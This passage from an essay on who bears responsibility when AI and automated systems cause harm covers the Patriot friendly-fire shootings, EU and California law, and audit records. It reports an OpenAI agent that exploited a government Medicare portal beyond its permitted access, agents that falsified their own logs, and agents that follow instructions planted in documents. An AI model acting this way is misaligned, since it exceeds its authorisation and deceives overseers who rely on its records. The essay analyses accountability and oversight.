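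A defender of Matthias can reply that this only assigns blame when someone was careless. Suppose the developer tested an agent thoroughly, the company followed the instructions and the analyst checked what she could, but the agent still disconnected a hospital server. Nobody behaved badly, so nobody can properly be blamed. That reply seems right, but it leaves a much smaller gap than Matthias described. The gap is also limited to blame, since a court can order a manufacturer to pay for a defective product without finding that anyone was careless.

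The gap can also be a matter of degree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* summarises the argument that the less people can control or intervene in a technology, the less we can reasonably hold them responsible for it. On this reading, an analyst who has two minutes and a summary carries some responsibility, but less than one who has an hour and the original evidence.

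Some philosophers think the problem is that too many people are responsible. The developer, the company and the analyst all contributed, so each can blame the other two, and the victim may find this hard to distinguish from a case where no one is responsible.

### The moral crumple zone

When a joint decision fails, the wrong person often gets the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) examined well-known accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage that followed. The title refers to the way the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. This protects the technology's reputation, even though the operator had only limited control over what the technology did.

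Sometimes the person nearest the failure is at fault. In March 2018 an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. The safety driver had been looking at her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the probable cause was her failure to watch the road, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Excusing every operator as a "crumple zone" would also protect negligent ones.

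But the NTSB also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and for doing too little about the complacency that sets in when people watch a machine that rarely fails. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company. So Elish's idea still holds against the objection if modified to allow that an operator who deserves some blame can still receive far more than her share.

SOC analysts can easily become crumple zones. The university SOC's rule that an analyst answers for every ticket means that someone must explain each decision. It doesn't mean that she could have prevented the error, and a manager who assumes she could have will punish her for a fault in the software.

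Legislators can shift blame away from the human. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 shields the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for how the car drives while an authorised self-driving system is in control. No comparable rule protects an analyst who approves an agent's plan.

### Meaningful human control

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to say when a person's control is real enough to support responsibility. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), they set two conditions:

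- Tracking: the system's behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for its effects.

Requiring human approval doesn't by itself satisfy either condition. Suppose a hospital wants to disconnect its infected servers from the network, except those that run ventilators. An agent that proposes to disconnect them all fails the tracking condition, because its plan doesn't reflect the decisive reason to keep the ventilator servers connected. The tracing condition is also unmet if the analyst who approves the plan doesn't know what those servers run and nobody else in the chain understands the danger. An agent that reliably kept the ventilator servers connected could meet both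 conditions without asking for approval each time, provided somebody understood the agent and took responsibility for what it did.

Critics object that tracking is too vague to test, because people's reasons conflict. The security manager wants the server offline, the doctor wants it running and the developer wants fewer support calls. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio later responded by ranking reasons by how closely they connect to an action. In driving, these reasons range from an immediate intention, such as braking now, to a general aim, such as getting home safely. The ranking makes the condition easier to apply, because designers can state which reasons a system has to follow, but it doesn't determine whose reason takes priority. The hospital still has to rule that patients come before containment.

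### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March 2003, one battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. On 2 April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

According to the British Ministry of Defence's published summary of its inquiry into the Tornado, the Patriot system had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Tornado had not responded to the electronic signal used to identify aircraft. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace that other units had.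 They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice at spotting false alarms.

The crew had a veto, but almost nothing to base it on. The inquiry found that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had waited. They couldn't know this, and if the missile had been real, waiting could have killed them.

In the second shooting, even the veto was unclear. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a history of autonomous weapons, the crew had an order to ready their launchers but no order to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once a launcher was ready, and a step that the people involved understood as preparation worked as approval to fire.

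Many people contributed to the Tornado's loss, including those who wrote broad criteria for recognising a missile, those who sent a battery into service without its communications equipment, and the crew. Commanders and designers had months to prevent it, while the crew had a minute. The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, giving the batteries possibly millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. With that many chances, even a very rare error was likely to occur eventually.

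The case is a poor example of Matthias's gap because the software applied rules that people had written, and its designers could foresee that broad rules would sometimes catch the wrong aircraft. The case fits Elish's concept better, because anyone who asks only who fired will blame the crew. It also badly fails the tracking condition, because the best reason not to shoot was that the aircraft was friendly, and the system had no working way to take this into account.

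A SOC analyst has more time than the crew did, but perhaps not much more. With 200 alerts in an eight-hour shift, she has 2 minutes and 24 seconds for each.

### An agent in the Medicare portal

In the Patriot case, there was at least a person between the machine and the harm. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government website, and no published account mentions anyone approving the step. OpenAI had given the agent an internal research task about medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, based on documents released to the Australian parliament, reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a health research institute. It then exploited a flaw in a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, which let it run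 instructions on the server without a password.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff first see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 88 |
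| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |
| 24 September | The government announces it | 97 |

Some reports date the access to 18 June, probably because it was still 18 June in California. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* describes the portal as an outdated system that researchers used for aggregate figures. The agent saw health statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patient records.

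OpenAI sent its warning to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed the delay after August to checking the facts. At a parliamentary hearing in October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, conceded that the response "was not good enough" and that OpenAI should have told those affected much sooner, even with partial information. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he also agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without the company's email.

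That concession also reflects badly on the government. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted investigators to find out why official systems had missed the intrusion. After the email arrived, it took another nine days to reach his office.

Later findings are limited. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review but did not publish the review itself. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that AI companies will have to report immediately when their models go rogue. But the recommendation was only to "consider" mandatory reporting, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027, and a new regulator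 would be able to impose penalties.

The review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for companies whose AI models do harm that they failed to take reasonable steps to stop. Prosecutors would then have to show what the company neglected, which is easier than showing that somebody meant the agent to break in. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the federal police had received no formal report of a crime over the June incident and had not opened an investigation.

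The four questions have different answers here. OpenAI's agent caused the intrusion, and the flaw in the portal made it possible. OpenAI could have prevented it by keeping the agent's safeguards on or restricting its internet access, and Services Australia could have prevented it by repairing or retiring the portal. OpenAI owed the explanation because it had the agent's records and for about a month was the only party that knew about the intrusion. Nobody has had to pay, and since the direct harm was minor, a claim for compensation would probably be small. A legal system that relied on compensation alone would give developers little reason to prevent or report an incident like this one.

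OpenAI's staff had noticed another agent's unauthorised internet access in late May, more than three weeks before the attack on this portal. The company therefore had some warning of the general risk, though it may not have foreseen this attack. No published evidence shows whether the people who ran the medical spending task knew about the earlier incident. If they didn't, whoever should have told them is responsible, so there is no responsibility gap.

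There was also no human crumple zone to absorb the blame, since no analyst had clicked "approve". Criticism went to the company and its executives. A human approver would certainly have been a more convenient person to blame, but she would have made the agent safer only if she could have recognised the attack.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design systems classed as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override a result and stop the system. The Patriot crew lacked several of these abilities, though the Act excludes military systems.

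Article 26 applies to deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system. They must follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it appears to pose a serious risk, and keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months.

These duties do not bind anyone yet, because an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, such as lifts. Even then, most SOC tools will probably stay outside the high-risk category. The Act lists AI safety components of critical infrastructure as high-risk, but its preamble excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. An analyst at an electricity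 company may therefore have no legal right to the training and authority that Article 26 gives someone overseeing recruitment software.

A deployer or developer that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The fine doesn't compensate victims, but they can seek compensation under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software, including AI supplied over the internet, as a product, so an injured person can claim from its manufacturer without proving carelessness. The claimant still has to show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it.

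The directive also helps claimants when AI makes evidence hard to obtain or a claim hard to prove. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

If a defective agent wrongly disconnects a hospital server and a patient is hurt, the agent's developer has to compensate the patient in full, even if a hospital analyst approved the step or an attacker helped cause the harm. The developer may then try to recover part of the money from the analyst or the attacker under national law.

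The clerk's employer cannot recover its £40,000 under the directive, because only individuals can claim, and only for injury, damage to property and loss of data outside professional use. A company that loses money has to rely on its contract with the developer or on ordinary negligence law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive that would have made fault easier to prove in AI cases, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

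AB 316, a California law in force since 1 January 2026, responds almost directly to Matthias. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took reasonable care, that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was partly at fault. The law does not decide how to divide responsibility among the people involved.

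| Law | Developer | Deploying organisation | Person operating the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Must make high-risk systems possible to oversee | Must appoint trained overseers with authority, monitor the system and keep logs | Has no separate duty under these articles |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Pays for harm from a defective product | Pays as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies the product | Has no liability under the directive |
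| California's AB 316 | Cannot blame the AI's autonomy | Cannot blame the AI's autonomy | Cannot blame it either, if the victim sues her |

### Who bears the risk of a misleading prompt

In the clerk's case, the law largely leaves the vendor to decide what counts as a defect. A vendor might decline to treat a misleading approval dialog, one that hides what the agent is about to do, as a security vulnerability. A flaw that isn't classed as a vulnerability may get no urgent repair or public warning, and the vendor can treat the user's click as her own decision. The user and her employer then bear the risk, although only the vendor can change the dialog.

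When customers bear the losses from a misleading dialog, the vendor has too little reason to fix it. Suppose 10,000 companies use an agent, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of losing £100,000 through such a dialog. The expected annual loss is £100 per company and £1 million in total. A £200,000 repair would be worthwhile overall, but the vendor would pay for it and its customers would get the benefit. For each customer, £100 is hardly worth a legal dispute. If a rule made the vendor pay even a quarter of the losses, its expected share would be £250,000 a year, which is more than the cost of the repair.

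A vendor that declined would be partly right. If every dialog that a careless person misreads counted as a vulnerability, security teams would have less time for flaws that nobody could avoid. A reasonable test is whether a careful user could have learned from the dialog what the agent was about to do. If not, the user's approval was no more informed than the Patriot crew's.

### Humans as handlers

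Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, proposes that people who work with autonomous and opaque AI should think of themselves as handlers, like those who work with military dogs, rather than as users. He is writing about fields such as war and medicine, where mistakes can quickly kill.

Wood begins his argument with a distinction, borrowed from the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, between trusting that something is capable and reliable and trusting that it is sincere and ethical. A targeting system might hit enemy vehicles reliably but take no account of civilians beside them, so a single score for its trustworthiness would be misleading.

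He then argues that trust doesn't depend on seeing how a system works. People can't see inside each other's minds, or a dog's, but they come to trust both through familiarity. A good handler knows the animal well enough to sense when conditions may make it misbehave. Training also shapes how an animal does a task. A hunting dog told to fetch may charge through any obstacle, whereas a guide dog will first keep its owner safe.

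Wood prefers to compare human-machine teams to a handler and an animal rather than to a centaur, the half-human, half-horse figure that military writers often use. A centaur has one will, so that comparison hides the possibility that a machine will do something its operator never intended. A handler expects that possibility and remains responsible for deciding when to let the animal off the leash. Wood thinks this makes responsibility clear, and that people should eventually regard such systems as collaborators.

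The proposal helps counter the excuse that a machine acted on its own. In the Medicare case, it directs attention to whoever gave internet access to an agent without its usual safeguards. In the Patriot case, it supports giving crews long practice with their own system's false alarms.

Familiarity is a weaker guide to AI than to dogs, though. Wood acknowledges that pet owners who trust their animals aren't necessarily good at predicting them, and that some technical knowledge is necessary. A developer can also replace a model overnight, leaving the analyst familiar with a system that no longer exists. Unlike a dog, an AI agent can follow instructions written in a stranger's invoice, and an analyst may have to watch 1,200 agents that can message each other.

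A more serious problem is that the handler could become a new crumple zone. Dog handlers usually train with their animals and can refuse to send them out. An analyst may not have helped choose or train the AI, and may have no authority to switch it off. Calling her a handler gives her more responsibility but no more control. The analogy can also make the organisation responsible, because when a police dog bites a bystander, the police force may have to pay as well as explain its training. But Wood's approach is fair to analysts only if an organisation gives them the time, training and power to refuse that the word "handler" implies.

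### Records for an investigator

To divide responsibility fairly, an investigator needs to know what each person knew and could do at the time. A log entry such as "approved at 14:02" shows only that somebody used a clerk's account to click a button.

| Question | Records that help to answer it |
|---|---|
| Who caused the harm? | Everything the agent read and where it came from, the version of the model, its instructions, and each action with its result |
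| Who could have prevented it? | The exact screen the person saw, how long she had, how many cases were waiting, who set the agent's permissions, and who received earlier warnings |
| Who must explain it? | The names of the people in charge at the developer and the deployer, when each learned of the incident, and whom they told |
| Who must pay? | Contracts, safety tests, the developer's instructions, any changes the deployer made, and evidence of the loss |

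Suppose the clerk's assistant asks her to approve a change to a supplier's bank account number. If the saved screen shows both the old and new numbers and a warning, and she had ten minutes to check them, she could probably have prevented the loss. If it shows only the words "update supplier record", the developer's design hid the crucial fact from her. If the developer had included a warning but her employer turned it off to save time, the employer is more to blame than the clerk or the developer. An ordinary log would record the same click in all three cases.

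Investigators can separate the clerk's actions from the assistant's only if the assistant has its own identity. The records also need to be somewhere the assistant can't alter them, since METR found that some agents in the Hugging Face attack had falsified theirs. An explanation the assistant writes afterwards can't replace these records, because it may not match what produced the action.

Organisations also have to keep records long enough. In the Medicare case, server logs from 19 June would have expired on 17 September under a 90-day limit. Services Australia's staff were still checking their logs on 18 September to see whether the agent had done more than OpenAI reported. Under the six-month minimum in Article 26, the June logs would have been available until at least December.

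Detailed records also have drawbacks. A saved screen may contain private data, and analysts may reasonably object to software that times every decision. The records may also cover only junior staff. If a company logs each analyst's clicks but not the meeting at which managers doubled her caseload, an investigator will find far more evidence about the analyst than about the managers.
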